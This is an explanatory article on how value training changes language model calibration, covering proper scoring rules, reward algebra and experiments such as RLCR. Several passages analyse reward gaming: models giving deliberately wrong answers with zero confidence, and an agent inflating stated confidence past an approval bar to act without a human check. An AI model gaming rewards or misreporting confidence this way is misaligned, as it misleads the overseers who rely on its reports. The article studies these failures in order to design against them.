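# Telling value training apart from damaged calibration in language models

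## What are calibration, belief and value training in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A doctor who asks a model how likely a diagnosis is, or a company whose software sends a model's doubtful answers to a human reviewer, relies on probabilities that the model produces. After the first round of training, developers usually train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful, harmless, fair, warm or agreeable. Its probabilities often fit the facts less well afterwards.

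A model's calibration score can get worse for several reasons. The model may hold the same estimate as before but state a different one. It may state the same estimate but act on it more cautiously. Or its beliefs about the world may have become less accurate. The tools for distinguishing these cases come mostly from weather forecasting and statistics, and using them requires a rough account of how training works.

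### From predicting text to training for values

In pretraining, the network reads text and predicts each next token, a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Trillions of such steps produce a base model, which continues text well but does not consistently answer questions.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to example requests. In preference tuning, a person or another model marks one of two answers as better, and training makes answers of that sort more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict people's rankings, and the language model then learns to write answers that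 the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and limits how far the model drifts from a fixed earlier copy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of preferences to check, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is right, and gives a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.

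Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open model family in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, and was followed by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The first 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train, including about 47 before post-training began. This fits an influential view, described by Laubrock (2026) in *Represented but misread*, that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mostly teaches it a format and a style. Training time is weak evidence for that view, since a short stage can still change a model a great deal.

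Value training is post-training that aims at a normative goal such as kindness, fairness or harmlessness, using any of the methods above. For example, Anthropic wrote a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses that statement to produce training material for later models, including conversations, responses that fit the values, and rankings of possible responses. Most preference data mixes values with other targets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style together as typical targets. So when a model's probabilities get worse after preference tuning, the values in the data are only one possible cause. Others include the style and the question-and-answer format.

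### Scoring a probability

A model is calibrated if the claims it gives 70% confidence turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level it uses. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be checked on a single one. A calibrated model's confidence can still be uninformative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

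The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total number. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Worse, a forecaster can push the result toward zero by giving the overall average every time, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

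Proper scoring rules close that loophole. A scoring rule attaches a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and the rule is proper if a forecaster who reports its true probability can expect the lowest penalty. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest weather forecaster could not game. Write q for the forecast, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two standard scores are then:

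Brier score = (q − y)²

Logarithmic score = −log q if the event happens, −log(1 − q) if it does not

Suppose the true probability is p. With probability p the Brier penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only at q = p, so announcing p minimizes the expected penalty. Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between q and y, its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), and a forecaster who believes 60% does best by announcing 100%.

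Pretraining uses the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that minimising this score amounts to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability distribution to data, and next-token training is a case of that. A base model is therefore trained entirely under a strictly proper score. However, the score rewards the right probability for the next token of a document, and documents contain errors, fiction and jokes. The 1-or-0 reward for a correct answer is not strictly proper. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

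### Four places to read a probability

Before anyone can score a model's probability, they have to find it, and there are four places to look.

- **Token probabilities.** Ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "Yes" as the next token. For longer answers, multiply the probabilities of the tokens and correct for length.
- **Frequencies over repeated samples.** Put the same question many times with some randomness switched on and count how often each answer comes back. The count should group answers by meaning, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, because "Britain" and "the UK" are one answer.
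- **Stated confidence.** Ask the model for a number.
- **Internal probes.** Record the activations inside the network while it works on questions with known answers, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the model's answer is right.

These four measures of confidence can disagree badly, even for one model on one set of answers. Damani and colleagues tested three of them on a model they had trained with 1-or-0 rewards on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Besides ECE, they measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Stated confidence was inflated, with an ECE of 0.37, and no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The token probabilities of the answer were about as inflated (ECE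 0.36) but separated right from wrong fairly well (AUROC 0.72). A probe had the best ECE, 0.10, but barely separated them (AUROC 0.55). How well calibrated this model is therefore depends on which measure of confidence is used.

How often repeated samples agree can also differ from the confidence a model states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model post-trained to forecast news events. As they increased the sampling randomness, the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. The model's stated confidence stayed at about 50% until the randomness became extreme, and its accuracy held at about 37% over the same range.

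Calibration also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice knowledge test, stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was clearly worse in African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability.

Even one of these readings can change with the prompt when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE. This complicates comparing a base model with its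 post-trained version, because the two usually work best with different prompts.

With four readings that need not match, none of them can simply count as what the model believes. A workable definition asks for more: a belief is a probability for a claim that holds across ways of asking and that guides the model's other answers. A report is just what the model says, or the figure it states. If a model gives a bridge a 95% chance of being safe and then, asked to plan a route for a loaded truck, goes the long way round to avoid it, the 95% looks like a report without a belief behind it. (Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is a matter of dispute.)

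### Two ways for forecasts to get worse

The Brier score mixes two failings that matter very differently here, and a little algebra separates them. Gather all the forecasts that use the same figure q_k, let n_k be their number, and let f_k be the frequency with which those events happen. Applying the two-line identity above inside each group, with f_k in the place of p, gives

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(q_k − f_k)² + Σ (n_k / N) f_k(1 − f_k)

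The sum on the left is the calibration part, which measures how far the figures lie from the frequencies. The sum on the right is the refinement part, which is small when the events in each group almost always or almost never happen. It does not depend on the figures themselves. Both are penalties, so lower is better. The split goes back to Frederick Sanders's 1963 work on weather forecasts, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error.

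In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin. In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. Only their Brier scores, 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, show that the second forecaster knows nothing about the pattern.

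Suppose there are 100 grant applications, 50 strong and 50 weak. Of the strong ones, 80% succeed, as do 20% of the weak ones. The original model gives the strong applications a 0.8 probability of success and the weak ones 0.2. Its developer then trains two new versions. Version A, trained to encourage people, gives the strong applications 0.9 and the weak ones 0.4. Version B, trained to treat all applicants alike, gives every application 0.5.

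| | Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier | ECE | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Version A | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.185 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Version B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Version A's forecasts are off by 0.1 for one half of the applications and 0.2 for the other. The average gap is the ECE of 0.15, and the average squared gap is the calibration part, (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The refinement part is unchanged because A still separates the strong applications from the weak ones. Version B gives every application a forecast of 0.5, and half of them succeed, so its calibration is perfect and its refinement part is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An auditor who looked only at ECE would make the wrong choice, rejecting A, which keeps all of the original's information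 about the applications, and passing B, which keeps none of it.

A's forecasts can be corrected without changing the model. Anyone who has seen enough outcomes can read "0.9" as 0.8 and "0.4" as 0.2 and recover the original forecasts. This is called recalibration, a correction that maps a model's figures to observed frequencies. Foster and Hart show that the refinement part of the Brier score is the lowest score any such relabelling can reach, so recalibration can bring A back to 0.16 but can never bring B below 0.25. The analyst has to fit the correction on held-out data from past cases and hope that new questions resemble it. A model that gives overly favourable forecasts for novelists but not for engineers would need a separate correction for each group.

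Something like each pattern appears in a real system, the HotpotQA model above. Its answers were right 63% of the time, so a constant forecast of 0.63 would get a Brier score of about 0.23. The probe had a good ECE but a Brier score of 0.24, so it did no better than a constant forecast, much like version B. The token probabilities had a far worse Brier score, 0.36, but carried the most information about which answers were right.

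Sarfati and colleagues found a cleaner case similar to version A. Their probe and their model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the stated confidence was too high, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice the probe's (0.093 against 0.044). Part of that gap comes from the set-up, because they trained the probe on known outcomes but did not correct the stated confidence. When they recalibrated the stated confidence of a different model, trained for maths, its ECE was slightly lower than the probe's.

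*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reports a result from image classification that is a warning for version B. On seven classifiers that sort pictures into 100 classes, one published recalibration method cut the average calibration part from 0.039 to 0.003, but the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865 (the paper lists these scores multiplied by 100). Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Earlier work that compared methods by calibration error alone had ranked this one best.

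### What value training might change

Separating calibration from refinement shows whether a set of figures still carries information, but not where in the model the problem is. Version A might believe 0.2 and report 0.4 to be kind, or it might have come to believe 0.4. Version B might no longer distinguish strong applications from weak ones, or it might still distinguish them internally but leave the difference out of its answers. Value training could change the belief, the report or the decision threshold.

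If training changes only what the model reports, its underlying estimate stays the same, and the model still uses that estimate wherever encouragement is not at stake. For example, it tells the weak applicant that the chance of getting a grant is 40%, but when someone asks it to budget for the number of grants likely to come in, it counts that application at 20%.

The decision threshold is the probability at which a model acts, warns, refuses or declines to answer, and it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a failed grant application wastes 1 unit of effort and a successful one brings a net gain of 3. If p is the chance of success, applying is worthwhile when 3p > 1 − p, or when p is above 25%, so a model that gives a weak application a 20% chance should advise against it. If training leads the model to treat the net gain as 9, the threshold drops to 10% and the model advises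 applying, even though its estimate is still 20%. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, ask for a similar change when they reject help given in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way" and count overcaution as a real harm. That passage gives more weight to the harm of refusing, without asking the model to underestimate how common harmful requests are.

Signal detection theory, long used in psychology and applied to language models by Laubrock, makes a similar distinction between a judge's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is the readiness to give one answer over the other. A shift in criterion moves all cases equally, so their order stays the same. It therefore cannot explain why a model starts to give weak applications higher confidence than strong ones.

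The remaining possibility is that the belief itself has changed, which can happen in two ways that match the two versions. If the belief is biased, the error in version A is now in the belief, and the model uses 0.4 for weak applications everywhere, including in advice, budgets and longer chains of reasoning. If the belief has lost information, as the answers did in version B, rewording the question doesn't bring the difference back.

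These are easy to confuse from the outside because they can produce exactly the same advice. A model that advises the weak applicant to apply may have kept its estimate at 20% and lowered its threshold from 25% to 10%, or it may have kept its threshold at 25% and raised its estimate from 20% to 40%.

Calibration, belief and values can also change together, and probably sometimes do, because one training run adjusts the weights that produce all three. For example, a model might come out of warmth training believing that a weak application has a 0.3 chance of success, where it used to believe 0.2. It might also state the chance as 0.4 and advise people to apply at any chance above 0.1. Recalibration would bring the stated figure back to 0.2, but the model would still budget as though three in ten weak applications succeed, and it would still advise people to apply at odds it once advised against.

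## Must training toward a goal distort a model's probabilities?

Training a model to be kind or harmless doesn't necessarily distort its probabilities, even though it changes the weights that produce them. Mathematically, a reward distorts a reported probability when the reward depends on that probability, and otherwise the honest report is still the best one. Experiments show that training can come fairly close to avoiding distortion, but nearly all of them reward correct answers, and correctness is easier to combine with honest probabilities than kindness is.

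### What a reward does to token probabilities

In preference tuning, a model usually gains reward for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of answer y, π(y) for the new one, r(y) for the reward and β for the weight on the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

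Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

and the maximum is at

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So the new probabilities are the old ones, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

With only two possible answers, yes and no, the formula becomes simpler. Let p₀ be the old probability of yes and p the new one. The log-odds of p is log(p/(1 − p)), and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

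log-odds of p = log-odds of p₀ + ( r(yes) − r(no) ) / β

Suppose the original model gives yes a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3 (2.33). If the reward for yes exceeds the reward for no by β, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72, to 6.34. The new probability of yes is 0.86.

DPO uses the same formula, solved for the reward. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model as β log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In this ideal case, someone who has both models can recover what the tuning rewarded by dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the original's.

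Whether someone who has only the tuned model can recover the original probabilities depends on how the shift varies across questions. If it is the same for every question, one correction undoes it. Adding 1 to the log-odds would turn the grant forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.92 and 0.40, close to those of version A, and subtracting 1 would restore the original forecasts. Large shifts are harder to undo in practice. A shift of 10 turns the same forecasts into 0.99999 and 0.99982, and telling them apart by repeated sampling would take tens of thousands of draws.

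Now suppose the reward favours yes only when the question is about a novelist. Training then raises one novelist's probability from 0.46 to 0.70 and leaves an engineer's at 0.70. The figure 0.70 now covers two groups with different chances, and if the groups are equally large, a single correction can only replace it with their average, 0.58. The order can also reverse, because a novelist's probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73, above the engineer's. Separate corrections for the two groups would fix this, but a reward model trained on people's preferences responds to many features of an answer, and nobody has a full list of them.

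A reward for correct answers also shifts the log-odds by different amounts on different questions, but it keeps the questions in the same order. If yes is right for 70% of a set of questions that look alike to the model, saying yes earns 0.7 on average and saying no earns 0.3, so the log-odds of yes shift by 0.4/β. They shift by 0.8/β where yes is right 90% of the time, and they don't move where it is right half the time. With β at 0.4, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.86 and 0.9 becomes 0.985. The model looks overconfident, but a single curve would correct every figure. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer most likely to earn the reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, saw something like this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to get maths answers right. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

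### A bonus for a higher number

The formula above describes how readily a model answers yes. When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is part of the answer, so a reward can depend on it directly.

Suppose a model believes that an event has probability p and reports q. It earns the Brier score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, plus a bonus of k × q because people like encouraging forecasts. Its expected reward is

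−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + kq

The slope with respect to q is −2(q − p) + k, which is zero at

q = p + k/2

With k = 0.2, a model whose belief p is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.8. The exaggeration worsens its Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 to its bonus. The belief is fixed throughout, and only the report changes. For beliefs below 0.9, the report is always 0.1 too high, so a reader who knows k can subtract 0.1 to recover the belief. Beliefs of 0.9 or more all produce a report of 1, so the reader can't tell them apart.

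The size of the shift depends on the scoring rule. Lovén and colleagues work out the general case. For the logarithmic score, the exaggeration is roughly k × p(1 − p), so a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of about 0.74, and beliefs near 0 or 1 hardly move. A reader could still recover the belief from the report.

That stops being true when the bonus depends on a threshold. The main case in Lovén and colleagues is an AI agent that may act without asking a person only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the bonus for reaching it is 0.04. Raising a report from p to 0.9 adds (0.9 − p)² to the expected Brier penalty, which is less than 0.04 whenever p is above 0.7. So an agent with any belief between 0.7 and 0.9 reports exactly 0.9, and an agent with a lower belief reports honestly. Beliefs of 0.75 and 0.85 now produce the same report, and no recalibration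 can separate them. A threshold bonus therefore damages both the calibration and refinement parts of the Brier split, while a steady bonus damages only calibration.

The overseer can still make good decisions with these reports. Suppose an agent should act alone only when its chance of success is at least 0.7. A bar of 0.9 lets through exactly the right cases, because the agent gains from exaggerating to 0.9 only if it believes its chance is at least 0.7. The overseer has to know how much the agent gains from approval, and that gain must be the same for every task and no more than (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Above that limit, some agents with beliefs below 0.7 will claim certainty and pass even a bar of 1.

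Lovén and colleagues tested these incentives on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 100 tasks in maths, general knowledge and coding. They sampled up to 32 answers to each task and kept the one with the best total of Brier score and approval bonus, taking the average token probability as the model's confidence. Selecting on the Brier score alone halved the Brier penalty, and adding the largest bonus raised it 41% from that lower level. With the bar at 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers to hard tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of answers without any selection. The selection relied on knowing the correct answers, and no weights changed, so the experiment shows which outputs such a reward favours but not how far training would move a model toward them.

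### Putting the value reward on a separate output

Suppose the developer wants the model to write encouraging letters to grant applicants and also to give honest forecasts. The reward can be

−(q − y)² + V(letter)

where y is 1 if the application succeeds and 0 if it fails, and V scores the letter's warmth. If V does not depend on q, the slope with respect to q is −2(q − p), and the best report is q = p. This holds however large V is. A reward for values leaves the best report alone as long as the reported number has no effect on it, and as long as the letter has no effect on whether the application succeeds.

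Lovén and colleagues prove a version of this with two roles, an actor that chooses what to do and a reporter that gives the confidence figure. The reporter is trained only on the Brier score, so its best report is the true probability, provided it has access to the actor's information. A small error σ in the reporter's estimates worsens the Brier score only in proportion to σ², but the share of tasks that end up on the wrong side of the approval bar grows in proportion to σ.

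These results describe the best possible outcome of training. They assume that training runs until no improvement is left and that the network has the capacity to produce both outputs well. They also assume that weight changes made for the letter don't change the forecast, which isn't guaranteed when the network uses the same weights for both.

The way reinforcement learning assigns credit makes such spillover more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that in standard GRPO every token of a response receives the same reward signal. When a letter scores well for warmth, training therefore also reinforces whatever number came after it. These accidental effects cancel out over many samples, but they add noise in a limited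 run.

Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and applying each reward only to its own tokens. Across five maths benchmarks, their model reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Without this separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. Separating the rewards therefore helped a great deal, even though one network produced both outputs in each case. The confidence reward was an absolute difference, which is not a proper score, so the low ECE is an experimental finding that the derivation above does not predict.

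Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. Calibration requires lower confidence, but training for accuracy raises average confidence because it reinforces right answers, which tend to be the more confident ones. However, they treat the model's accuracy as fixed when they derive the effect on calibration. In practice, rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, sometimes by more than the rise in confidence widens it.

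### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

Damani and colleagues trained models for both goals with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

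At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one earns −0.25.

Here the outcome that q forecasts is the correctness of the model's own answer, which the model controls. That opens a loophole. The surest way to a perfect calibration score is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it. The theorem that Damani and colleagues prove shows that their reward does not pay for this. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the probability p that the answer is right, because the Brier score is proper. With that honest report, the expected reward is

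p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, and an honest attempt with a 20% chance earns 0.04.

The logarithmic score fails this test even though it is strictly proper. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest model expects

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 when p is 0 and −0.19 when p is one half, and it stays negative until p reaches about 0.65. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn more by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it. A larger reward for correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it. If a right answer earns λ instead of 1, the expected reward still falls as p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + e^λ). This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so near p = 0 it outweighs any fixed reward for being right. The theorem extends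 to other proper scores as long as they are bounded and the correctness reward is large enough.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same reward by a different argument, starting from users who differ in how much risk they accept. A user with threshold t wants an answer only if its chance of being right, p, is above t. A fair score for that user is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, since the expected score of an answer is then p − t. Suppose the model states a probability q that its answer is right, and each user accepts the answer if q is above their t. Averaged over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a right answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one scores −q²/2. Doubling both gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. Users' values about risk stay in their thresholds,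 so the model can give every user the same honest probability.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer to create uncertainty. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
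|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, training for correctness alone lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, mostly because answers improved. If the models were overconfident at every level, as seems likely from the figures, average stated confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100% while accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. With RLCR, ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other datasets. The latter is about half the base model's 0.40, but still large.

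The RLCR model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones far better, so the training did more than lower its confidence on every answer. It may have taught the model to state a distinction it could already make, since the correctness-only model's token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

Damani and colleagues checked whether the instruction to discuss uncertainty could explain the gain. Giving the correctness-only model that instruction lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A second network trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers had nearly as low an ECE, 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but its AUROC on the other datasets was only 0.58.

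The pattern was similar after training on 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, ECE was 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 after RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (72.9% and 72.7%). On non-maths datasets, ECE was 0.49 and 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the base model. An RLCR variant first trained to imitate 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, seven points below plain RLCR.

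If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than the correctness-only model's totals did. The working definition of belief requires a probability to hold however the question is asked, so the RLCR model's stated probabilities had become more belief-like but were not fully consistent.

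Researchers disagree about whether the calibration term lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than one point on the tasks they trained for. Ma and colleagues ran RLCR on a newer model and found 32.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths contest, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training, but that contest has only 30 problems. Across all five of their maths benchmarks, the RLCR model averaged 56.5% and the correctness-only model 57.4% when both stated their confidence. The correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when its confidence came from token probabilities instead. The calibration term therefore probably lowers accuracy, usually by a few points or less. The theorem doesn't predict this loss, but it describes the end point of perfect training.

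*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier penalty across the set. This suits problems like medical diagnosis, where training toward a single best answer can suppress plausible alternatives. On a diagnostic dataset, three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model contained an average of 0.65 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.77 for one three-answer response from the extended model. However, the accuracy of a single chosen answer fell from 55% to 43%.

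### Which confidence rewards a model can game

Some reward functions do leave open the loophole that RLCR closes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, then trained models with rewards that leave it open and rewards that don't. In their setup, a right answer given with confidence q earns f(q), and a wrong one earns g(q). Under a well-designed reward, a model does best by reporting its true confidence and never gains by choosing an answer it thinks is less likely to be right.

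When the confidence part of the reward is proper, an honest model's expected reward changes with p, its chance of being right, at a rate of f(p) − g(p). For the expected reward never to fall as p rises, a right answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this at the lowest confidence. RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both get 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight on the Brier term makes it fail, because a right answer at zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0. An honest model's expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2.

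Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed, by difficulty of the question:

| Reward | Can a model game it? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
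| Correctness and logarithmic | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the double Brier reward, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the algebra for a model that gives up when its chances are poor. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. On a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy under both gameable mixed rewards fell to almost zero. On an easier maths set, the double Brier reward did hardly any damage, so the size of the risk from a gameable reward depends on the data.

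Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score can make it safe in practice. Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about a fifth of the correctness reward, which confines the loophole to answers with less than a 1 in 203 chance of being right. Accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the correctness reward alone. However, a reward can pass the mathematical test and still reduce accuracy. One reward that no model can game cut accuracy on the easiest of the difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%.

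Rewards that share the same ideal report can still differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally ended up less confident, though one model that often failed to follow the answer format was an exception. Developers can therefore build a value judgement into training. If they think false confidence does more harm than needless doubt, they can choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more. Imperfect training will then tend to err on the cautious side, while the ideal report stays at p.

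### When the goal is kindness

Correctness is unusually easy to combine with calibration as a training goal, because whether an answer is correct affects both the reward and the calibration score. Moral and social goals lack this link. Suppose a developer adds a reward V for kindness to the RLCR reward. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p², plus V if the answer is kind. Telling a weak applicant that the application will probably fail has an 80% chance of being right and gets no kindness reward, so its expected reward is 0.64. Telling the applicant it will succeed has a 20% chance of being right and an expected reward of 0.04 + V. If V is above 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by promising success and reporting 20% confidence in the promise.

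The number is still honest, but the response is strange, and training with human raters is unlikely to preserve it. Raters and reward models usually judge a whole response, including any confidence figure in it. A rater who finds "20%" discouraging will give the response a lower score, so V will depend on q and training will again reward higher numbers. To keep the outputs separate, a developer would have to hide the number from whoever judges kindness.

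Published training experiments that combine a proper score with a reward for kindness, harmlessness or people's preferences are hard to find. The nearest case is the approval bonus in Lovén and colleagues, but their experiment selected answers without training a model. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) outlines a calibration penalty for RLHF, but the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is not a proper score. The paper also notes that the penalty needs a known right answer, which most open-ended conversations don't have. This may partly explain why such experiments are so rare.

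Training with a proper scoring rule can teach a model to make predictions about values. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to estimate what share of raters would prefer one response to another. With a Brier reward, a 9-billion-parameter model had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.126 when they asked the untrained model for a figure. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.118 to 0.088, although a standard recalibration of its token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.083. The raters were simulated by another language model playing a range of personas. This training never put kindness and accuracy in competition, because the share of raters who prefer a response is a matter of fact. The result suggests that a calibrated model could predict what people would prefer, while a separate rule decides how much weight to give that prediction.

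### Keeping one output for honesty

Two proposals try to protect an honest output by design, one within a single model and the other by building a separate system. In the first, OpenAI's confession training, the model completes a task and earns its usual reward, then writes a confession that is rewarded only for being honest about what the model did. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison 2026). Unlike a person who reports their own wrongdoing, the model keeps whatever it gained from the bad behaviour and earns a further reward for admitting it.

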